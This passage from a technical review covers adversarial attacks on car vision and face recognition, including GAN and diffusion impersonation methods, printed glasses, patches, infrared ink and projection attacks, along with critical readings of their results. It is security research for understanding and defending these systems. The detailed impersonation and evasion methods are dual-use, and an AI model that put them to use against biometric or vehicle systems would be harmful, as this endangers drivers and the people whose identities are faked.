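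That is far higher than the 6.67% for hidden signs, which fits the prediction, but it isn't a controlled comparison because the attack, the cars and the signs were all different. The new patterns also transfer better. In digital tests on eight detectors, they succeeded 82.7% of the time on average, compared with 17.0% for SIB's fakes.

The patterns were less successful at looking innocent. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought they saw a real sign of the type in question when shown a pattern, compared with 90% when shown a genuine sign. Only 41% thought the patterns were likely to appear in daily life. A driver might find a pattern odd, but would have no obvious reason to connect it with a speed limit on the dashboard.

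Ma and colleagues warn that a false 5 km/h limit on a motorway could cause sudden braking and a rear-end collision. Their road tests recorded only what the cars displayed. In a simulator, a fake stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs, while fakes made with older methods never stopped it, mainly because the detector recognised them too late. Whether a production car would brake depends on what its software does with a sign. Many cars only inform the driver, who would probably ignore a 5 km/h limit on a motorway.

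### Walls and false distances

Cars have to recognise much more than signs. In March 2025 the YouTube presenter Mark Rober, a former NASA engineer, set up a wall painted to look like the road ahead. A Tesla Model Y hit it at 40 mph, while a Lexus fitted with lidar stopped in time, according to 98.7 The River's *Self-Driving Tesla Crashes Into Wall Painted to Look Like a Road* (2025). Rober was testing whether a car that relies on cameras can tell a painted road from a real one, and nobody had optimised the painting against a model.

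Another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, repeated the test soon afterwards with Tesla's more advanced FSD software. InsideEVs reports that a Model Y with an older computer and version 12.5.4.2 failed to stop on every attempt, so the driver had to brake each time. MotorBiscuit reports that a Cybertruck with newer hardware and version 13.2.8 stopped by itself twice. The improvement may be real, but the vehicle, computer and software had all changed. The evening light had changed too, which may have made the painting easier to tell from the road.

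Other attacks aim at the measurement of distance. A stereo system uses two cameras side by side, finds the same detail in both images, and measures how far it has shifted between them. The distance is

Z = f · B / s,

where f is the focal length in pixels, B the gap between the cameras and s the shift in pixels. With f = 1,000 and B = 0.3 metres, a shift of 15 pixels means that the object is 20 metres away. If the object carries stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, the software may match a stripe with its neighbour. The shift then comes out as 20 or 10 pixels, and the distance as 15 or 30 metres.

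University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that a team led by Sara Rampazzi found this weakness in every kind of stereo software they tried, including AI models. When they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, the system behind it underestimated the distance to part of the vehicle by enough to trigger braking. Fences and other regular objects can cause the same error without an attacker. The team tested real sensors and a real vehicle at the university's facility, but the university doesn't name a production model, so the result doesn't show that any particular car on sale is vulnerable.

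Tests on components also don't show whether an attack works on a car on sale. *DepthVanish* (Xing et al., 2025) used a printed patch to fool Intel's RealSense, a commercial depth camera but not a car product. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (2026) used pulsed light to exploit how some cameras merge several exposures into one image.

Outsiders often can't find out whether a manufacturer has fixed a flaw. Rampazzi's team also found weaknesses in thermal cameras and told the manufacturers, but she doesn't expect to hear back because companies tend to keep their technology secret (University of Florida, 2026).

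### Misuse on public roads

Researchers or video makers carried out every attack described here, and they chose the car and the place. None is a confirmed case of someone using an evasion attack to harm a driver on a public road. The most direct evidence about real misuse is Tesla's 2019 reply to Tencent, in which the company said it had never seen a customer affected by any of the research in that report. Tesla had an interest in saying this, and the statement is seven years old and covers only one carmaker and one set of attacks. McAfee, which had more reason to stress the danger, described its own work in 2020 as "highly academic at this time".

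Public records are a limited guide to real attacks. The OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Vulnerability Exposed in Demonstration Tests* (2025), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, lists the painted wall as a hazard and not an incident, because nobody was harmed. A real attack might never be recorded there. If a car briefly misreads a sign and the driver corrects the car, nobody has a reason to inspect the sign, and a strip of tape across the 3 on a sign could pass for vandalism.

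An attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign can more simply remove it or cover it with a bag, which works on every model and on human drivers too. An adversarial pattern has an advantage only if the attacker wants to mislead the software without people noticing.

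## How does the attentional attack on face recognition work?

Song and colleagues train a network, called A³GN (attentional adversarial attack generative network), to alter an attacker's photograph so that a face recognition system identifies it as someone else. The altered photograph should still look like the attacker. Once trained, the network can alter any photograph in a single pass, whereas the attacks of Szegedy and of Carlini and Wagner run a new search for every image.

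### Five networks

Training starts with two photographs of 112 by 112 pixels, one of the attacker (x) and one of the target (y). An encoder compresses the target's photograph into a latent code z of seven numbers. The first generator, G₁, takes the attacker's photograph with the seven numbers stacked on it as extra colour layers and produces the altered photograph x̂ = G₁(x, z). A second generator, G₂, is trained to turn x̂ back into x.

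Two more networks evaluate the result. The discriminator D₁ scores how much an image looks like a real photograph. D₂, the face recognition model under attack, computes embeddings of x̂ and y. Song and colleagues call D₂ a third player because a generative adversarial network normally has only two, a generator and a discriminator. D₂'s weights stay fixed during training, but its gradient is used to train G₁ to raise the similarity to the target, so the attack is white-box.

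According to *AdvFaceGAN*, a 2025 paper on a later attack in the same family, a 2018 method called AdvGAN had already combined a generator, a discriminator and a surrogate model to attack image classifiers. Song and colleagues added the encoder, the attention layers and the aim of matching an embedding instead of a label.

### What the training rewards

The training uses three losses:

- adversarial: L_adv = mean of D₁(x) − mean of D₁(x̂) − 10 · mean of (‖∇D₁(x′)‖₂ − 1)²
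- reconstruction: L_rec = mean of ‖x − G₂(x̂)‖₁
- cosine: L_cos = 1 − cos(D₂(y), D₂(x̂))

The discriminator learns to make L_adv large by giving real photographs high scores and generated ones low scores. The last term, in which x′ is a blend of a real and a generated image, keeps the scores from changing too steeply and makes training more stable. (The preprint prints a logarithm in the first term, which the standard formula lacks and which is probably a slip.) L_rec adds up the absolute differences between the original photograph and its reconstruction. The generators minimise

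L_G = L_adv + 10 · L_rec + 10 · L_cos.

In each round, Song and colleagues update the discriminator five times, then the generator once on L_G and once more on L_cos alone. The extra update gives impersonation more influence than its weight of 10 alone would. L_cos also keeps rewarding a closer match after the model has accepted the face, whereas the corresponding term in Carlini and Wagner's attack drops to zero once the attack succeeds.

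None of the three losses compares the altered photograph with the original, so nothing in the training directly limits the size of the perturbation. L_rec only requires that G₂ can recover the original photograph from the altered one. If G₁ darkened every photograph by a fifth, G₂ could brighten it again and L_rec would stay near zero, though anyone could see the change. The discriminator checks only that x̂ looks like a real photograph, whoever is in it.

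### The two attention blocks

A convolutional layer combines only neighbouring parts of an image, so it takes many layers to relate an eye to the chin. Song and colleagues add a non-local block to the encoder, which relates every position to every other in one step. For position i it computes

outputᵢ = xᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · g(xⱼ),

where xᵢ is the list of features at that position, g is a learned transformation and the weights wᵢⱼ depend on how well positions i and j match. In one common version, softmax turns the match scores into weights. If an eye has match scores of 2, 1 and 0 with three positions, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

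The generator has a squeeze-and-excitation block, which weights whole channels instead of positions. A channel is one layer of features, such as a map of where a certain kind of edge occurs. The block first averages each channel over the image to get one number per channel. A small network turns these numbers into weights between 0 and 1, and the block multiplies each channel by its weight, so channels with low weights have less effect. Song and colleagues suggest that the block helps preserve information about the target that the reconstruction loss would otherwise remove.

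### The white-box test

A³GN was trained on CASIA-WebFace, a collection of 494,414 photographs of 10,575 people. The trained network then altered photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a separate collection of 13,233 pictures, and each altered photograph was compared with the target's. The model under attack was ArcFace, with a decision threshold of 0.45, and the results are averages over five targets.

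The attack raised the mean similarity to the target from 0.026 to 0.559, and the share of photographs that ArcFace accepted as the target rose from zero to 99.59%. The angle between the average embedding and the target's fell from 88.5 to 56 degrees, below the threshold of 63 degrees. The mean similarity between an altered photograph and its original was only 0.16, so ArcFace also stopped recognising the attacker.

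Song and colleagues trained versions without the attention blocks to measure how much the blocks contributed. In a harder test, they gave the encoder one photo of the target and used ArcFace to compare the result with another photo of the same person.

| Version | Same photo: accepted | Same photo: similarity | Different photo: accepted | Different photo: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attention | 97.52% | 0.532 | 93.82% | 0.512 |
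| Non-local only | 98.12% | 0.543 | 95.08% | 0.523 |
| Squeeze-and-excitation only | 99.66% | 0.558 | 98.96% | 0.545 |
| Both | 99.59% | 0.559 | 98.92% | 0.546 |

The attack works almost as well without attention. Attention helps more in the harder test, where it cuts failures from 6.2% to 1.1%. Nearly all of that improvement comes from squeeze-and-excitation, and adding the non-local block lowered acceptance very slightly in both tests.

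Each trained network also works for only one target, as Song and colleagues acknowledge. To impersonate someone else, an attacker has to repeat the training, which takes 200,000 rounds. This limit may explain why a code of seven numbers is enough to describe a face. In a longer journal version of the paper, published in 2021, codes of three, five, seven and ten numbers all gave acceptance rates between 99.4% and 99.7%. If the length of the code hardly matters, the generator's weights probably contain most of the information needed about the target.

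### How visible is the change?

Song and colleagues' own measure doesn't support their description of the perturbations as almost imperceptible. They use the structural similarity index, which compares brightness, contrast and structure in small patches of two images and equals 1 when the images are identical. They set 0.9 as the mark of good quality, and only 5.2% of the altered photographs reached it, compared with 3.5% when the attack didn't use attention.

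They fairly object that the index is not a strict guide to what people see, but they offer only sample pictures in its place, with no test on viewers. They also concede that the altered faces look slightly like the target, especially around the nose and eyes. Both results are unsurprising, because the loss functions reward likeness to the target and don't directly penalise departure from the original.

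### Models the attacker has not seen

For models that took no part in the training, the preprint reports no acceptance rate at the 0.45 threshold. It instead gives "mAP", which here means the acceptance rate averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, though the term usually refers to a measure of how well a system ranks search results. A face with a similarity of 0.555 passes the 56 thresholds from 0 to 0.55, so it contributes about 56%. The average over all faces is therefore close to the mean similarity, except that negative similarities count as zero. This matches the white-box results, where a mean similarity of 0.559 goes with an mAP of 56.28%, and 0.532 with 53.74%. An mAP of 56% therefore doesn't mean that the attack fooled the model 56% of the time.

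Photographs made with ArcFace as the third player had an mAP of 17.7% on a network trained with ordinary softmax, 12.3% on SphereFace and 9.1% on MobileFaceNet. When Song and colleagues trained the attack directly on the softmax network and on SphereFace, the mAP was 45.3% and 49.0% respectively.

These numbers limit how many faces could have passed. If 40% of the faces had scored above 0.45, the average would have been at least 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18. The acceptance rates at that threshold were therefore at most about 39%, 27% and 20%, and probably far lower, because these limits assume that every other face scored zero. Song and colleagues say only that the images slightly disturb unseen networks.

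The MobileFaceNet results are also inconsistent. The preprint reports a 0.297 rise in mean similarity and an mAP of 9%. The similarity between unaltered photographs of different people is normally near zero, so the mAP should be about 30%.

### A substitute that needs the targets' embeddings

The journal version tries to improve transfer by replacing the third player with a substitute network S, which learns to imitate several target models T₁ to T_N at once. In effect, it minimises

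L_est = mean of ‖T̄(x) − S(x)‖₁ + mean of ‖T̄(x̂) − S(x̂)‖₁,

where T̄ is the average of the targets' embeddings after scaling each to length 1. The printed formula takes only the lengths of the embeddings, but the text makes clear that it means the scaled embeddings themselves. The generator then uses the gradient of S, so the attacker doesn't need the targets' weights.

Throughout training, the attacker needs the target models' embeddings of both the original and altered photographs. With 200,000 rounds of 32 photographs, that comes to 6.4 million originals and as many altered versions for each target model. An outsider would more likely get only a similarity score or a yes-or-no answer, and a service would have good reason to notice millions of requests. The journal version calls this a black-box attack, but the attack requires much more access than most outsiders have.

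The results are hard to interpret. The mAP rises to between 28% and 29%, and the gain in similarity rises to between 0.48 and 0.52. The mean similarity can't exceed the mAP, so the average face is below the threshold of 0.45 according to the first figure but above it according to the second. The text names ArcFace as one of the three targets, but the results table lists the softmax network instead, which seems to be the model the substitute started from. Song and colleagues add that these photographs show a stronger outline of the target's face.

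### Searching among faces instead of pixels

Later researchers looked for changes that would affect many face recognition models in the same way. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition with Generative Models* (Xiao, Gao and colleagues, 2021) restricts the change to a glasses-shaped region and compares two ways of filling it. The usual way is to adjust the pixels directly. With this method, allowing larger changes first improved transfer and then reduced it, which suggests that the patch relied on quirks of the surrogate.

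Their alternative uses StyleGAN2, a generator that turns a list of numbers, the latent vector s, into a realistic face. They search for

the s that maximises cos(f(x with h(s) inside the mask), f(y)),

where h is the generator, f the surrogate and y the target's photograph. (They write the objective as a distance between embeddings of length 1, which amounts to the same thing.) The search can then fill the glasses only with parts of faces that the generator can draw. The table shows the results of impersonation on 400 pairs of photographs from the CelebA-HQ collection, with ArcFace as the surrogate.

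| Content of the patch | Accepted by CosFace | Accepted by FaceNet |
|---|---|---|
| Target's own features, pasted in | 37.0% | 30.0% |
| Pixel search starting from the attacker's face | 36.75% | 27.25% |
| Pixel search starting from the target's face | 49.75% | 34.25% |
| Search with a generator trained on faces | 58.25% | 46.25% |
| Search with a generator trained on cars | 9.5% | 10.75% |

Pasting in the target's eye region worked as well as an ordinary pixel search. The generator trained on faces did clearly better than both, so it must have done more than copy the target. The generator trained on cars is the best control. Its patches fooled ArcFace itself 98.5% of the time but almost never transferred to other models, which is strong evidence that patches transfer because of their face-like content.

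The choice of surrogate also affects the results. When FaceNet was the surrogate, the face generator did worse on CelebA-HQ than the pixel search that started from the target's face. The experiments only partly support the expectation that dodging is easier than impersonation. Patches designed on ArcFace succeeded at dodging against FaceNet in 93.75% of cases, twice the rate for impersonation. But with CosFace as the surrogate and ArcFace as the target, dodging succeeded in 54% of cases and impersonation in 66%.

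### Smiles, glasses and moustaches

*Adv-Attribute* (Jia, Yin and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to the whole face. It uses StyleGAN to edit five attributes: smiling, glasses, a moustache, blur and pale skin. For each attribute, a small network adds a disturbance to the edit, based on the difference between the surrogate's features for the attacker and for the target. At each step, the method updates the attribute that would bring the face closest to the target. A second loss penalises edits that deviate from the genuine attribute, and the method adjusts the balance between the two losses as it runs.

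Jia and colleagues tested their attack on 1,000 pairs of faces from CelebA-HQ, using two surrogate models to attack a third. It succeeded 44.3% of the time against IR152, 50.2% against MobileFace and 31.8% against FaceNet. Projected gradient descent, a standard pixel attack that takes many small steps, succeeded 26.0%, 29.9% and 3.5% of the time. Removing the method for choosing attributes lowered the new attack's success rates by less than four percentage points, and removing the adjustable balance lowered them by less than two. These two components contributed little, as did A³GN's attention blocks. Most of the benefit seems to come from editing facial attributes instead of individual pixels.

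*Generating Transferable and Stealthy Adversarial Patch via Attention-guided Adversarial Inpainting* (2023), which presents a rival method, reports lower transfer for Adv-Attribute. In its tests, Adv-Attribute succeeded about 85% of the time in what appears to be the white-box case and between 22.5% and 31.8% of the time on other models.

### Diffusion models

Newer attacks use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images and can therefore create or alter them. Ahmadieh and Karimian (2026), in *Adv-TGD*, started from Stable Diffusion 2.1, a public model that generates images from text. It works on a compressed version of the image, which is also called a latent. For each pair of attacker and target, the attack repeats these steps 65 times:

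1. Compress the attacker's photograph and mix in a fixed amount of noise.
2. Let the diffusion model predict the noise, and subtract it.
3. Keep the result only inside a mask around the face, and restore the original elsewhere.
4. Turn the latent back into a picture and measure its similarity to the target with several surrogates.
5. Use the gradient to adjust the diffusion model slightly.

Adjusting the whole model for each pair would take too much computation, so Ahmadieh and Karimian use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each large weight matrix unchanged and adds the product of two thin ones. At rank 16, the rank they use, this means training 32,000 weights instead of a million for a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix. Producing one altered photograph takes about 88 seconds on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre chip. A³GN instead needs long training for each target but almost no computation for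 each new photograph.

The main loss is

L_id = average over the surrogates k of max(0, τₖ + Δ − sₖ),

where sₖ is the similarity to the target, τₖ the surrogate's decision threshold and Δ a safety margin. With a threshold of 0.167 and a margin of 0.05, a similarity of 0.1 gives a loss of 0.117, while 0.3 gives none. The search therefore stops pushing on a surrogate it has already fooled and works on the others. Two further terms pull the embedding away from the attacker's and towards the target's. A text description of the target's appearance plays a part only late in the process. In a test against IR152, leaving it out lowered the success rate from 91.0% to 87.8%.

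Adv-TGD used three surrogate models to attack a fourth and averaged 85.9% across four models and two photo collections. The next table gives results on CelebA-HQ for three of the models. The first two rows of attacks come from Jia and colleagues, and the rest come from Ahmadieh and Karimian, who also tested three earlier diffusion attacks: Adv-Diffusion (2024), Adv-CPG (2025) and DiffAIM (2025).

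| Attack | IR152 | MobileFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent (pixels) | 26.0% | 29.9% | 3.5% |
| Adv-Attribute | 44.3% | 50.2% | 31.8% |
| Adv-Diffusion | 51.3% | 68.7% | 33.9% |
| Adv-CPG | 77.0% | 88.0% | 63.5% |
| DiffAIM | 80.6% | 93.1% | 64.1% |
| Adv-TGD | 90.6% | 96.2% | 63.4% |
| No attack | 2.1% | 13.6% | 0.8% |

Transfer has improved greatly since 2018, but the average overstates how well the newest attack works against an unfamiliar model. Jia and colleagues note that FaceNet's design differs clearly from those of IR152 and MobileFace, which makes it the hardest test here. The three newest attacks perform almost equally well on FaceNet. Part of the rise in the other columns may come from the surrogates. Ahmadieh and Karimian added IRSE50, which belongs to the same family of networks as IR152, so an attack on either one could be developed on a closely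 related model.

These rates would also be lower in a system with stricter thresholds. Both research groups set each threshold at a false match rate of 1%, so one comparison in 100 between different people should pass without any attack. For IR152, Jia and colleagues give this threshold as 0.167, or an angle of 80 degrees, whereas A³GN had to reach 0.45 on ArcFace. Similarity scores from different networks are not directly comparable, but a success at 0.167 could still be a clear failure at 0.45. The thresholds were also looser than 1% on these photographs, since MobileFace accepted 13.6% of the unaltered ones. The experiment had only five targets, so one face that resembles many others could have raised that figure.

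A month later, *DiffAttack* (Ahmadieh and Karimian, 2026) dropped the mask and the text and let the diffusion model alter the whole picture. The average success rate was 84.9%, about the same as before. Other researchers create a new face instead of editing the attacker's. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2025) did this with a single batch of 100 images sent to a commercial service.

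### A fooled model or a changed face?

Adv-TGD scores 0.981 on the structural similarity index, while most of A³GN's photographs scored below 0.9. But Ahmadieh and Karimian measured this after blending the altered face back into the original photograph, so the untouched background raises the score. Their peak signal-to-noise ratio of 28.2 decibels corresponds to a typical change of about 10 grey levels out of 256, background included, compared with about one grey level in Chernikova's attack on steering directions. Ahmadieh and Karimian's published pictures show the jawline, eye shape and skin texture becoming more like the target's as the search proceeds.

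This makes the model's mistakes harder to identify than they are in pixel attacks. When a perturbation is too faint to see, the photograph still shows the attacker, so the model is plainly wrong. But when an attack reshapes the attacker's face to match the target's, a person might also accept the two photographs as the same person. The attack has then produced a good likeness, which is a real danger for any system that accepts uploaded photographs but doesn't show a special weakness in neural networks. Asking people whose face they see would distinguish the two cases, but the papers on A³GN, Adv-Attribute and Adv-TGD report no such test.

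Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *StyleAT*, deal with the problem by limiting the edit. Their attack, BoundStyle, aims at dodging. It looks for a change δ to the latent vector l of the attacker's photograph that minimises

cos(F(G(l + δ)), F(xₑ)), with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ β,

where G is the generator StyleGAN3, F the face recognition model and xₑ the attacker's stored photograph. They choose β large enough for the attack to work but small enough for a person still to recognise the face. The limit has the same role as the L2 distance in a pixel attack, but it applies to the numbers that describe the face.

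Shapira and colleagues also found that attacks of this kind may not work only by visibly editing the face. DiffPrivate, a strong diffusion attack, lost much of its success after ordinary JPEG compression. Compression removes fine pixel detail but leaves a changed jaw or expression intact, so they conclude that DiffPrivate also adds a hidden pixel perturbation of the conventional kind. They found no clear sign of this in BoundStyle.

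Ahmadieh and Karimian analysed the spatial frequencies of photographs altered by Adv-TGD and found mostly coarse changes, as one would expect if the attack edits the shape of the face. But when they moved the method to a newer image generator, FLUX.1, they noticed that it tended to succeed by adding fine static, which they could only partly suppress.

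## Do face attacks work in front of a real camera?

A³GN and its successors alter stored photographs, in which the attacker can change every pixel. An attacker in front of a real camera can change only their own appearance or the light that reaches the lens.

### From an altered photo to an altered face

In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues found that every attack succeeded when they could alter the whole face in a stored photograph, with an average change of only 1.7 brightness levels per pixel. Printing such a perturbation and scanning it back in caused an average error of 22.9 levels, more than 13 times as much. Errors of this size would swamp the pattern even if an attacker could paint it onto their skin.

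A worn attack therefore has to use larger changes in a smaller area. It must also survive changes of angle and light, as a roadside billboard must, and changes of expression, without attracting attention. Sharif and colleagues confined the change to printed spectacle frames, which covered about 6.5% of the picture, and searched for the colours r that minimise

Σ loss(f(x + r), t) + κ₁ · TV(r) + κ₂ · NPS(r).

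The sum runs over several dozen photographs x of the wearer. The model is f, and t is the person to impersonate. TV, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it favours smooth patches, which cameras record more accurately. NPS, the non-printability score, is near zero for colours the printer can reproduce and higher for others. The constants κ₁ and κ₂ weight these two terms.

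Three of the researchers wore the glasses in a room without outside windows. They attacked one model that recognised 10 people and another that recognised 143, and dodging succeeded if the model identified the wearer as anyone else on its list. Dodging worked in 80% to 100% of the images. The wearer with the lowest rate needed larger frames, probably because the model associated glasses with him, as he was the only one of the ten people who wore them in the training photographs.

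Impersonation was less reliable. Of six attempts, two worked in every image, two in 88% of images and two in 16%. The researchers then required a minimum confidence for a match, set so that almost nobody would pass as someone else by accident. The two attempts that had worked in every image still did, but the 88% rates fell to 48% and 75%, and the 16% rates fell to zero.

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2018), in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, trained a generator to draw patterns that resemble real glasses and fool the model. Three people tested the glasses on four models while moving their heads. Dodging worked in 97% of video images, up from 67% with the 2016 method, and impersonation worked in 68%, up from 31%.

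The 68% average leaves out failed targets. When the glasses for one target didn't work, mainly because the printer couldn't reproduce their colours, the researchers picked another target at random. They tried 22 targets to get 12 successes, one of which worked in only 3% of images. Counting the ten failed targets as zero lowers the average to 37%. The comparison also favours the new method, because the results for the old method cover only the targets where the new one had succeeded.

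The generator accounted for how light changes the printed colours of the glasses. Without this step, one wearer's dodging rate under varying light fell from 88% to 40%. Between 20% and 52% of the images that dodged one type of model also dodged the other type. In a survey, 301 people judged 45% of the patterns designed for printing to be real, compared with 61% of genuine patterns, though they saw flat drawings rather than someone wearing the glasses.

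### A forehead patch

The eyeglass attacks were white-box. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a patch, GaP, designed using only the similarity scores from an ArcFace model. GaP is a symmetrical grey pattern for the forehead, meant to let any wearer dodge recognition. The search starts with a blank patch and tries 32 random soft-edged blobs at a time. It keeps the one that most reduces the similarity between photographs of the same person, then repeats for 10,000 to 20,000 queries.

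Ten people wore the patch in one-minute videos, walking towards the camera indoors and in daylight. For each frame, the software searched for the closest match in a large photo collection that included ten photographs of each participant. With ArcFace, the closest match was the wrong person in 63% to 72% of frames. With FaceNet, which was not used to design the patch, the closest match was wrong in 92% to 99% of frames.

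The apparently excellent transfer to FaceNet may simply mean that FaceNet is easy to confuse. In tests on stored photographs from LFW, pasting in a stranger's forehead dodged FaceNet 68% of the time, while GaP did so 86% of the time. Against ArcFace, the rates were 6% for the stranger's forehead and 81% for GaP. Kaznacheev and colleagues do not report testing a plain patch on the ten participants, so it is unclear how much of the FaceNet result is due to the pattern.

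Dodging on video can fail if the system recognizes the person even once, so the share of fooled images overstates the protection. Hiding a road sign from a car that remembers signs is difficult for the same reason. By contrast, an impersonator at a door that allows repeated tries may need only one image that fools the system.

### Near-infrared cameras

Some face recognition systems, including those on certain phones and laptops, use near-infrared cameras. These systems supply their own invisible light, so they work in the dark and make-up has little effect on them. Printed colours also look different in near-infrared, so many attacks designed for ordinary cameras fail.

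In *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models*, Xie, Wen and colleagues (2025) used ink that absorbs infrared light but is hard for people to see. Their method needs only the model's identity scores and searches for the best shape and position of four patches on the face. They compared it with infrared glasses from a 2023 study and with ink placed at random. The table shows how often each attack succeeded in about 350 video images taken as the head turned.

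| Model | Optimised ink | Infrared glasses | Random ink |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeSt | 95% | 100% | 91% |
| LightCNN | 83% | 55% | 29% |
| LightCNN-DVG | 80% | 23% | 14% |
| LightCNN-Rob | 71% | 79% | 50% |
| Average | 82% | 64% | 46% |

Random ink did almost as well as optimised ink against ResNeSt, so that result is weak evidence for the method. Optimising the ink clearly helped against LightCNN and LightCNN-DVG. Those gains depended on using a model of how skin reflects infrared light to predict what the camera would record. Without that model, the optimised patches averaged 45%, no better than random ink.

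The video lasted 35 seconds, and Xie and colleagues don't say how many people took part. For impersonation in front of the camera, they report only that the score for the wearer's true identity fell, which doesn't show that the model accepted the wearer as the chosen target.

### The second check

None of these physical tests included presentation-attack detection, a separate check on whether the face in front of the camera is live and undisguised. Some detectors look for the texture of a printed photograph or for moiré, the wavy pattern that can appear when a screen's pixel grid interferes with the camera's. Others measure depth or infrared light, which skin reflects differently from paper or a mask. A system can also prompt the person to blink or turn their head.

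The detector usually combines such cues into a score and compares it with a threshold. A stricter threshold stops more attacks but also rejects more genuine users. International standards define how to measure both missed attacks and wrongly rejected users.

To impersonate someone, an attacker has to pass both this check and the matcher, which compares embeddings. If the two outcomes are independent, an attack that passes the matcher 90% of the time and the check 10% of the time succeeds in 9% of attempts.

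Whether the matcher or the detector is harder to fool depends on the attack. A good photograph of the target gets past the matcher because it shows the target's face, so only the detector can stop it. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (Ibsen, Ide and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier studies in which matchers mostly accepted over 90% of printed or replayed photographs, and more accurate matchers seemed more vulnerable. Adversarial glasses should get past the detector more easily because they leave most of a live face in view, with its natural depth, skin and movement, but they have to make the matcher give a wrong answer.

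### Faces on T-shirts

Ibsen and colleagues at Hochschule Darmstadt in Germany studied T-shirts printed with a face. The attacker covers their own face so that the camera detects the one on the shirt. Nobody optimises the picture against a model, so this is a presentation attack but not an adversarial example in the usual sense. The researchers say border authorities have already identified such shirts as a possible means of attack, and they cite guidance from Frontex, the EU border agency, and from Germany's federal office for information security.

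Eight people wore 100 different shirts with computer-generated faces on them in eight poses, for a total of 1,608 attacks. Three face-detection programs located the shirt face more than 99% of the time on average. They usually found the wearer's real face too, but only 8% of the time when the wearer covered it with their hands. In an earlier study from 2023, the same group found that two recognition systems accepted about 99% of shirt faces when the attacker knew the photograph on file.

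That study also tested five detectors. The best had an error rate of about 12.5% when set to miss attacks as often as it rejected genuine people. These detectors analyze a cropped picture of the face, which removes the most obvious clue, that the face is in the middle of someone's chest.

The new detector uses the whole picture. One program finds people, another finds faces, and the detector measures how far the lowest face is below the top of the person. The distance is small for a real face and large for one on a shirt. This rule separated 1,608 attacks from 152 genuine recordings without an error.

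The genuine recordings came from only 19 people in front of a white wall. Even if all 152 recordings were independent, a perfect result would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 2%. The rule also assumes that only one person is in view, which is reasonable at a border gate that admits one traveller at a time but not in a crowd. It would miss a shirt held up in front of the wearer's real face, so Ibsen and colleagues suggest combining the rule with ordinary detectors.

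### Projected faces and printed masks

Other researchers have tried to change the matcher's input without an obvious photograph or patch, for example by projecting a pattern of light onto the attacker's face. *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020), a survey, reports that this method worked against FaceNet, SphereFace and one commercial system.

*Adversarial Camouflage* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) describes AT3D, which adjusts the coefficients of a 3D face model to design a textured mask that an attacker can print and wear. Like the StyleGAN2 patches of Xiao and colleagues, it searches among plausible faces instead of individual pixels. The paper reports that this improves transfer and that the attack can get past both recognition and presentation-attack detection. But the mask needs specialised printing and has to fit the wearer's face precisely. A later method,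 ProjAttacker, projects a 3D mask with light, which avoids the printing but needs a projector and controlled lighting.

Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Ghost Attack*, set out to defeat three checks at once: the matcher, presentation-attack detection, and morph detection, which looks for images that blend two people's faces. They used Pepper's ghost, a 19th-century stage illusion in which a sheet of glass reflects a second image into the scene. The camera records

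captured image = (1 − R) × real face + R × projected face,

where R is the share of light that the glass reflects, about 9% in their tests. The projected face therefore has to be about ten times as bright as the real one to contribute equally.

The attacks mostly failed against the matchers. The next table shows the share of attacked video images that each matcher accepted as someone else, at a false match rate of 1%.

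| Matcher | Accepted as the projected person | Accepted as an uninvolved person |
|---|---|---|
| MagFace | 0% | 0.04% |
| AdaFace | 5.5% | 0% |
| buffalo_l | 7.3% | 0% |
| VGG-Face | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| ArcFace | 0% | 13.5% |

The highest rate Fitzsimmons and Czajka report is 32.75%, for ArcFace at a false match rate of 5%. Most of those matches were to people who had nothing to do with the attack, and a secure system would normally use a much stricter threshold.

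The three presentation-attack detectors accepted 80% to 96% of images with a strong projection. However, the test used photographs on a laptop screen in place of live people, and a detector should reject such images. The detectors accepted 90% to 95% of them even without the projection, and adding it made two of the three reject more images. Fitzsimmons and Czajka argue that live subjects would give the same results because the software treated the screen images as genuine, but this shows only that the detectors were weak.

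The four morph detectors missed 16% to 61% of the attacked images at a setting meant to reject 3% of genuine images. One detector also missed all of the conventional digital morphs, and another missed 40% of them.

Fitzsimmons and Czajka say the attack breaks all three checks at once, but they report a separate success rate for each check, not the share of images that passed all three. If the outcomes were independent, between 1% and 4% of images would pass all three as the projected person with buffalo_l as the matcher, depending on the detectors. The true share could be higher or lower. The test is therefore evidence of a possible weakness, particularly in morph detection, but it does not show that the attack can reliably get past a complete system.

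### Dodging as protection

When police search camera footage for a wanted person, a successful dodge means they miss a suspect. Dodging may also be the only way for someone at a protest or in a shop to avoid being identified without consent. Sharif and colleagues mentioned both uses in 2016 and noted that glasses offer deniability, because the wearer can plausibly blame the software for the failure. Dodging achieves little at a passport gate, since a traveller whom the system can't match to their passport still has to satisfy an officer. The border authorities are concerned that T-shirts could be used for impersonation.

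Some privacy tools alter photographs before people post them. Fawkes, released in 2020, alters them so that a model later trained on them learns misleading features. This makes it a poisoning attack rather than an evasion attack. Such tools can't protect someone whom a stranger photographs in the street. When better recognition models appear, people also can't update the protection in photographs that others have already copied.

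Borsukiewicz and colleagues designed face paint in stripes or chevrons, defined only by width, angle and colour so that people can copy the patterns by hand. A gradient search adjusts these values to lower the similarity between photographs of a face with and without the paint. The same pattern is meant to work on every face.

They first tested the patterns on photographs, using an image generator to add the paint. The best pattern cut average recognition accuracy to 26%. They then painted 20 volunteers and took 1,120 photographs, with and without paint, in five poses and at two distances. The next table shows how often the models matched two photographs of the same volunteer.

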